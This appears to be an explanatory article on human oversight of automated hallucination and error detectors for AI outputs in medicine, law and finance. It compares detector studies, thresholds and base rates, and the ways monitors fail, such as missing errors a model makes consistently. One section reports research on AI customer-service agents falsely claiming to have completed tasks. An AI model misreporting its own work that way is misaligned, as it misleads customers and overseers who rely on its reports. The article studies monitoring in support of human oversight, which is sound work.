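# Human oversight of automated error detectors in medicine, law and finance

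## What an automated error detector does and what its verdict can be used for

An automated error detector is a program that judges whether another AI system's output is wrong or unsupported. The output can be a diagnosis, a legal citation, a figure in a financial summary or a page of text. The system that produced the output is called the primary model, and the detector's signal that an output is suspect is called a flag. Large language models have increased the need for detectors because their mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers. The best-known of these mistakes is the hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or that its source does not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that earlier language models often produced plain nonsense, which made their errors easier to notice.

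An automated error detector checks the output of a primary model, and a person decides what to do when it flags a possible error. In a hospital, an AI system reads a head scan and reports no bleeding. The detector analyses the same scan, reaches a different result and flags the report, and a radiologist makes the final diagnosis. In a law office, a language model drafts a brief. The detector looks up every cited case in a database of judgments and flags two that it cannot find, and the lawyer decides what goes to the court. In a bank, a model summarizes a company's annual accounts. The detector compares each number in the summary with the accounts and flags a revenue figure that does not match, and an analyst corrects the summary or leaves it unchanged.

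*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such arrangements as two layers. In its example, also about bleeding on head scans, the task layer contains the AI tool that highlights suspect regions and the clinicians who use it. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance, and software that flags possible misdiagnoses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that requires at least one person to monitor the system and be able to step in. They treat the software as optional support. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

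A hospital, law firm or bank that uses an error detector may be tempted to let it replace some of the human checking. The organization has to decide whether to allow this or to use the verdict only to inform a person who still checks every output.

### How detectors find errors

Detectors use four main kinds of evidence. The first is agreement among repeated answers. The detector puts the same question to the primary model several times and flags an answer that changes between attempts. The second is comparison with a source, in which the detector retrieves relevant documents and tests whether they support the output. The third is the verdict of a second model, which reads the output, usually beside the source, and either follows written instructions alone or has been trained on labelled examples of errors. The fourth is signals inside the primary model, chiefly the probabilities it assigned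 to its own words, since low probabilities suggest guesswork.

All of these methods have weaknesses. According to Alansari and Luqman, agreement checks are poor at detecting subtle factual errors, comparison with a source depends heavily on the quality of the documents, and trained detectors need good labelled data. Methods that use the model's own uncertainty often fail when the model is confident and wrong. Alansari and Luqman recommend combining methods because none performs well in all circumstances.

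Combining detection methods helps only if they fail on different cases. A primary model that has learned a falsehood from its training data may repeat it every time and assign it high probability, so checks of agreement and confidence will both miss the error. A judge model trained on similar data may also accept the falsehood. When the primary model and the detector both get a case wrong, they make a shared error, which the detector does not flag.

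### Diagnostic aid or safeguard

An error detector can be used as a diagnostic aid, where its verdict informs a person who still checks the output, flagged or not. The same detector, with the same accuracy, can also be used as a safeguard, where the verdict itself blocks or releases an output, or determines which outputs nobody checks.

A diagnostic aid differs from a safeguard in what happens to outputs the detector does not flag. If a person examines them as carefully as before, the detector is a diagnostic aid. A miss then does little harm, because the person is as likely to catch the error as they would be without the detector. If unflagged outputs go out unread, the detector is a safeguard, and every miss reaches the patient, the court or the client. A detector that automatically blocks flagged outputs is also a safeguard, whatever happens to the rest. This case is easy to recognize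 because work disappears without anyone having decided to stop it.

Unread outputs are easier to overlook when a person reads some of the others. Suppose an associate in a law firm checks by hand every citation the detector flags, and no others. The firm may well describe the tool as an aid, since a person is involved, but the detector's verdict on the unflagged citations is final. In a mixed arrangement, a team might read all the flagged outputs and a random tenth of the unflagged ones. The detector is then a safeguard for the nine-tenths of unflagged outputs that nobody reads.

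The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers a fairly pure diagnostic aid, software that analyses medical images and alerts clinicians to urgent ones. The software looks for disease rather than another AI system's mistakes, but the rule also covers the cases it doesn't flag. The device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care remains the default for every case. A scan without an alert therefore gets the reading it would have had anyway, though perhaps later, because alerts for some patients can push other patients' images down the queue. The FDA lists this delay among the risks.

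### What a safeguard must satisfy

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots distinguish between safeguards and independent protection layers. The glossary of P2SAC, Purdue University's process-safety centre, defines a safeguard broadly, as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events after an initial failure or reduces the consequences. An independent protection layer must be able to stop that chain, and neither the initial failure nor any other layer may impair it. An error detector that releases outputs without human review needs to meet something like this stricter standard, because no one is there to catch the errors it misses.

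*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires a protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a layer must be able to detect the dangerous condition, determine what to do, and act in time. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank does not qualify by itself, even if it has its own sensor, because an alarm does not close a valve. The guidance treats such a device as an enhancement to another layer. Likewise, an error detector's flag becomes part of an effective safeguard only when a rule specifies the response and there is a program to carry it out by holding the output back, or a named person with the time and authority to do so.

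Independence rules out shared parts. If a faulty gauge causes a tank to overfill, an alarm that relies on the same gauge cannot count as protection, and the same goes for a shared valve or human operator. For error detectors, the shared part might be a language model that both writes the output and judges it. It might also be an outdated document that the primary model summarizes and the detector uses as its reference. The guidance allows "sufficient" rather than absolute independence, but only after a detailed analysis of how each element can fail. Two AI models that learned from much the same text would hardly count as absolutely independent, so they would need that analysis. Even then, the credit can be modest. Engineers may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system.

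Auditability requires operators to keep records and to know how a layer's performance can degrade, what signs to check for and how often. They must also be able to confirm that the checks are rigorous. If people form part of the layer, the guidance also calls for practical tests of them, such as emergency exercises. A hospital could similarly test a detector by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many it flags. It would also need experts to read a sample of the unflagged outputs to find missed errors, which look to the user exactly like correct outputs.

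A buyer of detectors could easily repeat mistakes that safety engineers have made. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed early assessments of overfill protection after the Buncefield explosion and found, among other failings, optimistic figures for human error, double counting of the benefit from human tasks, and no consideration of common-cause failures. If a detector misses one error in ten and a reviewer also misses one in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if their misses are unrelated. If both find the same cases hard, or if the reviewer reads less carefully because the detector is there, they miss more than that, and the rate can come close to one in ten.

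### The four outcomes of a verdict

Whether a detector is good enough for either use depends on how often it errs, and it can err in two ways. A wrong output with a flag is a true positive. A wrong output without a flag is a false negative, or miss. A correct output with a flag is a false positive, or false alarm, and a correct output without one is a true negative. Three ratios follow from the counts:

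- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact wrong, which is what a user wants to know on seeing a flag. It depends on more than the detector. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong before any checking. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

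Precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When errors are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than true ones, because it checks far more correct outputs than wrong ones.

### Twenty errors in 1,161 reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for this. It examines peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess a submitted paper, and counts a claim in a review as a hallucination if the paper contradicts it or does not support it. For example, one reviewer asked why a paper's threshold was 0.5, when the paper gave it as 0.2. Two expert annotators compared 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, with the papers under review. They worked without any detector's output and found 20 hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%. Reviewers made these errors, not a primary model, but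 the arithmetic is the same.

Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews. One was Qwen3-32B, an open language model that the team had trained on planted review errors. Another was Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that worked from written instructions alone.

| | Trained Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 20 | 17 |
| False negatives (misses) | 0 | 3 |
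| False positives (false alarms) | 252 | 3 |
| True negatives | 889 | 1,138 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 7% | 85% |

The Qwen detector found every error, but only about one in fourteen of its 272 flags was correct. Nearly all of Claude's flags were correct, but it missed three errors. The formula shows how much the base rate contributes to these results. The next table keeps each detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the share of reviews that contain an error.

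| Base rate | Precision, trained Qwen3-32B | Precision, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 33% | 97% |
| 1.7% (the real reviews) | 7% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 24% |

Developers often test detectors on data in which errors are common, which can make the detectors look more precise than they are in real use. On an artificial test set from the same project, a version of the Qwen detector reached a precision of 96%. The published scores imply that about half the reviews in that set contained a planted error, and that the false-positive rate was about 4%. At the real base rate, those error rates would have given a precision of roughly 28%. The further fall to 7% occurred mostly because the detector raised false alarms far more often on real reviews than on artificial ones. In a separate check by Lin and colleagues, the result was similar, with the annotators confirming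 11 of 200 consecutive flags on reviews from the same conference. Some false alarms arose where a reviewer had merely repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

The Qwen detector is the better first screen. It cuts the number of reviews to check from 1,161 to 272 and, in this sample, misses none of the 20 faulty ones. It would work very badly as an automatic block, because it would also suppress 252 sound reviews. Claude is much better suited to blocking, since it would stop 17 faulty reviews while holding back only three sound ones. However, it gives weaker grounds for leaving the unflagged reviews unread, because three of the 20 faulty reviews would remain among them, a reduction in undetected errors by a factor of just under seven.

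Lin and colleagues advocate AI as "a diagnostic aid rather than an autonomous decision-maker", which is in some tension with their proposal to use the Qwen detector as a screen and have a person or a stronger model judge its 272 candidates. Under that plan nobody reads the other 889 reviews, which makes the detector a safeguard. The case for the plan is that the detector found every error, but there were only 20, and a detector with a true sensitivity of 86% would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. Handing the final judgement to a stronger model would not be safe either, because if Claude had given the same verdicts at that stage, it would have missed the same three errors.

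### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors reach a verdict by computing a score and flagging the output if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Where to set it depends on the consequences of missing an error and of raising a false alarm.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose whichever verdict has the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Leaving the output unflagged then costs, on average, *p* × (cost of a miss). Flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is the better choice when

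*p* ≥ (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold is a 50% probability of error. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%, and the detector should flag many outputs that are very probably right. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The loss from fraud grows with the size of the payment, so the right threshold varies from case to case. A hospital might likewise want a lower threshold for a drug dose than for an appointment time.

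Doctors can also use the rule in reverse, to find out how much worse a patient considers one kind of error than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1 ÷ (1 + 4) is 20%.

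The same accounting can rank whole detectors. If each false alarm in the peer reviews counts as one unit of loss and each miss as four, the 20 errors add up to 80 units with no detector and no checking. Claude's three misses and three false alarms add up to 15. The Qwen detector's 252 false alarms add up to 252, which is worse than having no detector. If a miss counts as 100 units, the totals are 2,000 with no detector, 303 for Claude and 252 for Qwen, so Qwen ranks first. The two detectors tie when one miss counts as much as 83 false alarms. If an editor needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the Qwen detector is a better choice than Claude only where preventing one missed error justifies almost 14 hours of work.

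The harm from false alarms and misses depends on the detector's use as well as on the subject. In a diagnostic aid, a false alarm wastes some of the reader's time, and a miss may do no harm, because the reader can still catch the error. In an automatic block, a false alarm destroys or delays good work. Where nobody reads the unflagged outputs, a missed error does its full harm. A threshold chosen for one of these uses will generally be wrong for another.

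The rule also assumes that *p* is a probability, and a detector's score may not be. Elkan points out that one common type of classifier gives estimates too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in the right order, and recommends finding the threshold by trial. A change in base rate also distorts scores, and Elkan proves a formula that corrects for it. The user converts the detector's score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Suppose a detector was trained on data in which half the outputs were wrong, and it gives an output a 90% chance of error, or odds of nine to one. Where only 1.7% of outputs are wrong, the corrected probability is about 14%. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, which was not true of the Qwen detector when it was applied to real reviews instead of artificial ones.

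### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

People change their behavior in response to a warning system, which all of this arithmetic leaves out. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a flag, from reliance, which is relaxing when there is no flag. A radiologist who takes a second look at a scan because it was flagged is complying, and one who reads unflagged scans faster is relying.

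In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on the system's precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged outputs that are correct. That share can be misleading when errors are rare. Of the reviews that Claude left unflagged, 99.7% were sound, but 98.3% of all the reviews were sound before any checking, so a program that never flagged anything would score 98.3%. If a detector also raises many false alarms, most of its flags are wrong, while the outputs it leaves unflagged are nearly always correct. Experience then gives the user reasons both to ignore the flags and to stop checking the rest.

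Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated verdict instead of checking for oneself. For example, a radiologist might change a correct diagnosis after a false alarm, or a lawyer might file an invented citation because the tool did not flag it. Automation bias can also change a detector's role. A hospital's protocol may require a full reading of every scan, but if readers only glance at the unflagged ones, the detector is working as a safeguard, and the hospital may never have tested whether it is fit for that role.

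## Hallucination detectors offered as filters and as aids

People who build hallucination detectors disagree about how to use them. Some would let the detector withhold any answer it flags, as a safeguard. Others offer theirs as a diagnostic aid and want a person to keep checking every output. The detectors on both sides are roughly similar in accuracy, so accuracy doesn't explain the disagreement.

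### A filter for questions about medical images

A language model that is guessing tends to give different answers when someone repeats the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this tendency to build a score, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method groups answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", don't count as disagreement. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is low when most answers fall into one group and high when they are spread over many. Farquhar and colleagues suggested using the score either as a filter, with the system refusing to answer high-entropy questions, or as an aid, with the system warning the user about them.

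Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignores meaning. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The radiology filter comes from Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. Their software puts the same question about a medical image to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) 15 times, at a setting that makes the answers vary. The same model then compares every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 210 comparisons, and sorts them into groups. The "discrete" version of the score needs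 only the size of each group:

Entropy = −Σ (*p* × log₁₀ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the 15 answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The result is 0 if all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 if no two do.

Suppose a clinician asks what a chest X-ray shows, and the model answers "pneumonia" nine times, "pulmonary oedema" three times and "pleural effusion" three times. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.133 + 0.140 + 0.140, or about 0.41. Wienholt and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3. The system would release this answer at 0.6 and withhold it at the stricter 0.3.

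Even the strict threshold of 0.3 allows a good deal of disagreement. If the model gives one diagnosis nine times and a contradictory one six times, the entropy is 0.292 and the answer still passes the filter. When the answers form two groups, only an eight-to-seven split exceeds the threshold, with an entropy of 0.30006.

### What the filter withheld and what it released

Wienholt and colleagues tested the filter on 706 questions. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public set of radiology images with short questions. The other 206 used clinical images from routine examinations, and the model had to give the diagnosis that four radiologists had agreed on. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer systems have since overtaken. Each model also answered each question once at a low-variation setting, and the researchers marked that answer right or wrong.

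| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no filter | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions withheld at 0.6 | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 65.9% | 60.4% |
| Questions withheld at 0.3 | 53% | 29% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers released at 0.3 | 79 of 334 | 158 of 499 |

(Wienholt and colleagues print 62.9% for GPT-4o at 0.6 and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at 0.3, but the gains and the breakdown by dataset in their own results give the higher figures used here.)

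At the strict threshold, the filter stopped 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers (a sensitivity of 77%) but also withheld 110 of its 365 correct ones. With GPT-4.1, it stopped only 161 of 319 wrong answers (50%), because that model's answers varied less. Wienholt and colleagues conclude that users need to set the threshold separately for each model.

Much of the improvement came from a change in the mix of questions. VQA-Med has 125 questions in each of four categories: the type of scan, the viewing plane, the organ, and the abnormality. Both models got 70% to 83% right in the first three categories and only 13% or 14% right on abnormalities. The strict filter withheld 114 of GPT-4o's 125 abnormality answers but only 11 of its answers about the type of scan. If the filter had withheld the same number of answers from each category but chosen them at random, accuracy on VQA-Med would still have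 risen from 59% to about 73%, compared with the actual 79%.

For GPT-4.1 on VQA-Med, simply refusing all abnormality questions and answering the rest would have worked better than the strict filter. The filter released 373 answers, of which 76% were right, while the simpler rule would have released 375, with 80% right. The rule costs nothing to run, whereas Wienholt and colleagues estimate that the filter costs about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o.

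The filter did little good on questions about abnormalities, which are also where a clinician would most want help. At the strict threshold, GPT-4.1 still answered 31 of the 125 abnormality questions and got three right, so its accuracy fell from 12.8% to 9.7%. GPT-4o answered 11 and got four right. The test may also have been easier than clinical practice, since it used single flat images and, for the clinical scans, slices that people had already selected as informative.

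Wienholt and colleagues argue that human review is "not scalable for routine clinical use", and they recommend the filter's strict threshold for diagnostic decision support. Yet they call the study a proof of concept and say that in safety-critical work nobody should act on a released answer until a radiologist has verified it. They also suggest showing radiologists the score as an alternative to withholding answers. If radiologists verify every released answer, however, the filter has not solved the problem of scale that motivated it.

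### Why a consistently wrong model passes

If the model gives the same wrong answer 15 times, all the answers fall into one group and the entropy is 0, the same as for a question the model always gets right. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o wrongly described an image as a "noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0, so no threshold could have filtered out the error. Farquhar and colleagues' method targets arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details of how the model runs, and they say it does not help with systematic ones, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

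In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. On errors that varied between attempts, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The definition almost guarantees a low score, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no correct answer can have a lower entropy than that.

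A filter based on agreement may catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The fall in sensitivity from 77% with GPT-4o to 50% with GPT-4.1 fits that pattern, though two models are too few to establish it.

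Adding signals from a second model improved detection in all of Tan and colleagues' main tests. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often Llama would accept the error if it were used as a judge and read Qwen's answer.

Long texts are also harder for detectors because one false statement can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed a first fabrication than on the first fabrication itself. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims. Once a model has written that a patient had surgery, it may describe the recovery quite consistently. A filter that works on one-line answers could therefore miss more in a full radiology report.

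### HALT and Prompt Embedding Probes

Asking a question 15 times takes a lot of computation, so some detectors use signals from the original answer instead. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns as it writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. HALT takes the probabilities of the 20 highest-ranked tokens at each step, which turns an answer into a series of numbers. A small neural network processes the series in both directions and estimates the probability that the answer contains a hallucination, giving most weight to the parts of the answer where the network's internal signal is strongest.

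The order of the probabilities matters. Shapiro and colleagues tested HALT on existing datasets covering ten kinds of task, from summarizing to mathematics. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for wrong and correct outputs separately, then averages the two results on a scale from 0 to 1. HALT scored 0.67, while the best method that used only averages and similar summaries of the same probabilities scored 0.43. Random guessing in proportion to the number of wrong and correct outputs scored 0.51.

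HALT's performance depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues trained one version on probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B and applied it to those from Qwen 2.5-7B. The score dropped from 0.67 to 0.54, just above random guessing. A user who changes the primary model therefore needs a new detector, although training one takes only minutes on a single graphics processor.

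Performance also depends on the type of task, and a buyer who saw only a single average would miss the differences. Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT's results with published figures for semantic entropy on three datasets. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 and semantic entropy's was 0.55. On CoQA, which consists of conversational questions, HALT scored 0.65 and semantic entropy 0.78. Neither did well on news summaries, where HALT scored 0.59 and semantic entropy 0.47.

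Shapiro and colleagues expect any detector of this kind to miss some hallucinations and flag some sound outputs, so they recommend that safety-critical settings keep "human review of flagged and unflagged outputs alike". They also warn against using HALT, or any current detector, where people might take a low score as a guarantee that the output is correct.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) detect errors from a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the answer is wrong. They also add a few artificial tokens to the input and train them together with the probe, so that the hidden state carries more information about errors. The language model does not change. The user needs access to a model's internals, which commercial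 providers usually don't give, but this model can be different from the one that wrote the answer.

The probes worked well on the kind of question they were trained on. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, they reached an AUROC of 0.87 on trivia, 0.78 on school mathematics and 0.84 on medical exam questions. Mrykhin and Malykh then trained probes on two of these datasets and tested them on the third, using another model, Gemma 3 12B. The scores were 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medicine and 0.52 on mathematics, so a probe trained on trivia and mathematics was barely better than chance on medical questions. The change of model may account for some of the drop, but a simpler probe also did badly in the same test.

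Mrykhin and Malykh note that both misses and false alarms can cause harm. Because their method transfers weakly, they warn that it could give "a misleading sense of safety" outside the settings they tested, especially in medicine. They recommend it only as a supporting signal.

### Agents that report success when they have failed

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, can also make false statements about their own work. An airline's agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and studies it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked the final state of the database. False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline conversations and 47% in the retail conversations.

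Advani's detector is simple. It counts words and pairs of words in the transcript, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and feeds the results to a standard classifier. A user then decides what share of conversations to flag for human review, starting with the most suspicious. At a flag rate of 10%, the detector found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The published rates imply that about 70 of every 1,000 conversations in the test contained a false success, which gives the following numbers:

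| Conversations flagged per 1,000 | False successes found | False alarms | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 |

Reviewing 200 conversations instead of 100 finds only 12 more errors. When 100 conversations are flagged, about 2% of the rest still contain a false success, compared with 7% of all conversations before any checking.

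General-purpose language models did worse as judges. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, while the simple detector reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. Advani reports that the best judge found 13% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, but that figure is not comparable with the detector's 72%. The judge's precision and sensitivity imply that nearly half the conversations in its test set were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the conversations could catch at most about 22% of the false successes.

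Advani calls the detector a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor. It, too, transfers poorly between domains. When it was trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC was no more than about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the database. In simulated telecom support, where the customer could check the result independently, false success made up only 3% of failures, though other differences between the domains may have contributed.

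### The argument for a safeguard

The argument for letting a detector decide by itself is that there is too much AI output for people to review, that people miss errors even when they do review it, and that a filter that stops some errors is better than none. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, come close to this position. They call semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". They don't expect to eliminate the risk, so they aim to reduce it with several layers of protection. They also call human review essential and propose sending low-confidence outputs to clinicians. But if clinicians see only those outputs, the gate is a safeguard for the rest, which no clinician checks.

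*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI system to draft 7,545 clinic notes in two months. They formally rated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for errors, though they may well have read many more before signing. Whether 7,545 notes are too many to review depends on how long each review takes. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, all 7,545 notes would have taken about 566 hours, or roughly two hours a week for each physician, which is substantial but feasible. The claim that there is too much output to review is even weaker in radiology if a radiologist has to read the scan anyway. It is much stronger for a company whose agents handle thousands of customer conversations that no employee would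 otherwise read.

Human reviewers miss some errors. *For the record* reports that omissions are particularly hard to notice because the reader has to recognize what is absent. But it also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. At its strict threshold, the radiology filter stopped between half and three-quarters of wrong answers by withholding 29% to 53% of all answers. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but these numbers give no reason to prefer the filter to the reviewer. Human error is a better argument for adding a detector than for removing the person, provided the two tend to miss different things.

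A partial filter is better than none if people read the released answers as carefully as they did before. Suppose a reader without a filter catches 90 of every 100 wrong answers, so that ten get through. A filter that stops half of the 100, as the radiology filter did with GPT-4.1, leaves 50 for the reader. If the reader now catches fewer than 80% of those, more wrong answers get through than without the filter. This could happen even to a careful reader, because a filter based on agreement removes answers that the model gives inconsistently and leaves the ones it repeats, which may also be the more plausible mistakes.

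A filter that stops half the errors is an improvement if nobody would have read the answers anyway. But if a hospital releases unread answers only because it has bought a filter, its patients would face errors that would not otherwise have reached them.

### The argument for an aid

Opponents argue that a person should go on checking everything, because detectors err in both directions and perform worse on new data, and because people take a low score as a guarantee.

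The first of these claims is true of every detector described here, but it is also true of people, and it doesn't rule out a safeguard. An organization can set the threshold according to how much harm each kind of error does, as Elkan's rule prescribes. False alarms may also do little harm. When the radiology filter withholds a correct answer, the radiologist works without it, as before. Misses are the harder problem, and what matters is how many remain. A customer-service company might tolerate false successes in 2% of unflagged conversations. The radiology filter's released answers were wrong 24% of the time with GPT-4o and 32% with GPT-4.1, and no hospital could accept those rates without a further check.

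Poor performance on new data is the strongest part of the case, because users may have no way of noticing it. They can adapt the detector to local conditions, and Advani's results show that 50 to 100 examples of each kind can be enough to recover much of the loss. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it held up better on unfamiliar questions than a trained alternative. However, it still needs a suitable threshold for each model, and the radiology results varied enormously between types of question. Local adaptation can justify reducing human checking but not eliminating it, because adapting a detector requires correct labels from the new setting. Someone has to produce these by checking outputs, including unflagged ones, and repeat the work when the primary model or the questions change.

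The warning about low scores is a prediction about how people will behave, and neither Shapiro and colleagues nor Mrykhin and Malykh tested it with users of their detectors. Wienholt and colleagues leave open whether their filter would make radiologists rely too much on the answers it releases. A developer could try to reduce the danger by showing how often unflagged outputs are wrong. The warning also applies to diagnostic aids, because readers can relax even where a rule tells them to check everything. So anyone who recommends an aid on these grounds needs some evidence that people will keep reading the unflagged outputs properly.

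### What the disagreement turns on

The two sides compare the detector with different alternatives. Wienholt and colleagues compare a filtered model with the same model unfiltered, and the filtered model is more accurate, at 76% against 52%. Shapiro and colleagues start from a workflow in which a person verifies the outputs, and ask what would be lost if that person stopped. Both can be right, because the same detector may improve a service that nobody checks and still be a poor substitute for a radiologist.

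Before choosing, an organization therefore needs to know what would happen to the outputs without the detector, how many errors remain among the unflagged outputs in its own work, and how many of those a person would catch. Developers' descriptions of their tools are a poor guide to how many errors remain. In testing, Advani's detector, offered only for triage, cut the error rate among unflagged outputs by about two-thirds, whereas the radiology filter at its strict threshold cut it by half with GPT-4o and by less than a third with GPT-4.1. None of these figures will hold for another organization's models and questions. To find its own, an organization would need people to read both flagged and unflagged outputs, at least for a time, as Shapiro and colleagues recommend.

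## A brain-scan monitor that compares one AI with five others

Detectors that ask one model the same question many times fail when the model repeats its mistake. One remedy is to compare the model with others trained separately. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford University team's attempt at this, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). EMM is an error detector for software that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. In the team's main test, it monitored an FDA-cleared commercial product.

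For each scan, the product gives the hospital a yes or no and a list of suspicious image slices, but the hospital can't see the product's design, training data or internal probabilities. This rules out any detector that depends on signals inside the primary model. EMM can still be used because it needs only the scan and the product's answer.

### How the monitor sorts cases

EMM consists of five neural networks with different designs. The team trained each one separately to do the primary model's job, using up to 18,370 head scans from a public competition that the Radiological Society of North America ran in 2019. Each network processes a new scan 30 slices at a time, averages the results and gives its own yes-or-no answer. EMM then counts how many of the five answers match the primary model's.

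That count puts the case into one of three groups. "Increased confidence" means that the primary model is right more often than usual at this level of agreement, "similar confidence" that it is right about as often as usual, and "decreased confidence" that it is right less often. Only the last of these is a flag. The thresholds depend on what the primary model reported:

| Networks that agree | Primary model reports a bleed | Primary model reports no bleed |
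|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

The monitor flags a reported bleed when at least three of the five networks disagree with the primary model. It flags a report of no bleed only if all five disagree, so a case still counts as "similar confidence" when four of the five detect a bleed that the primary model missed. The rule for negative readings is this strict because most of them are correct, and a looser rule produces more needless reviews. Fang and colleagues tried flagging negative readings when two or fewer networks agreed, and judged the result worse.

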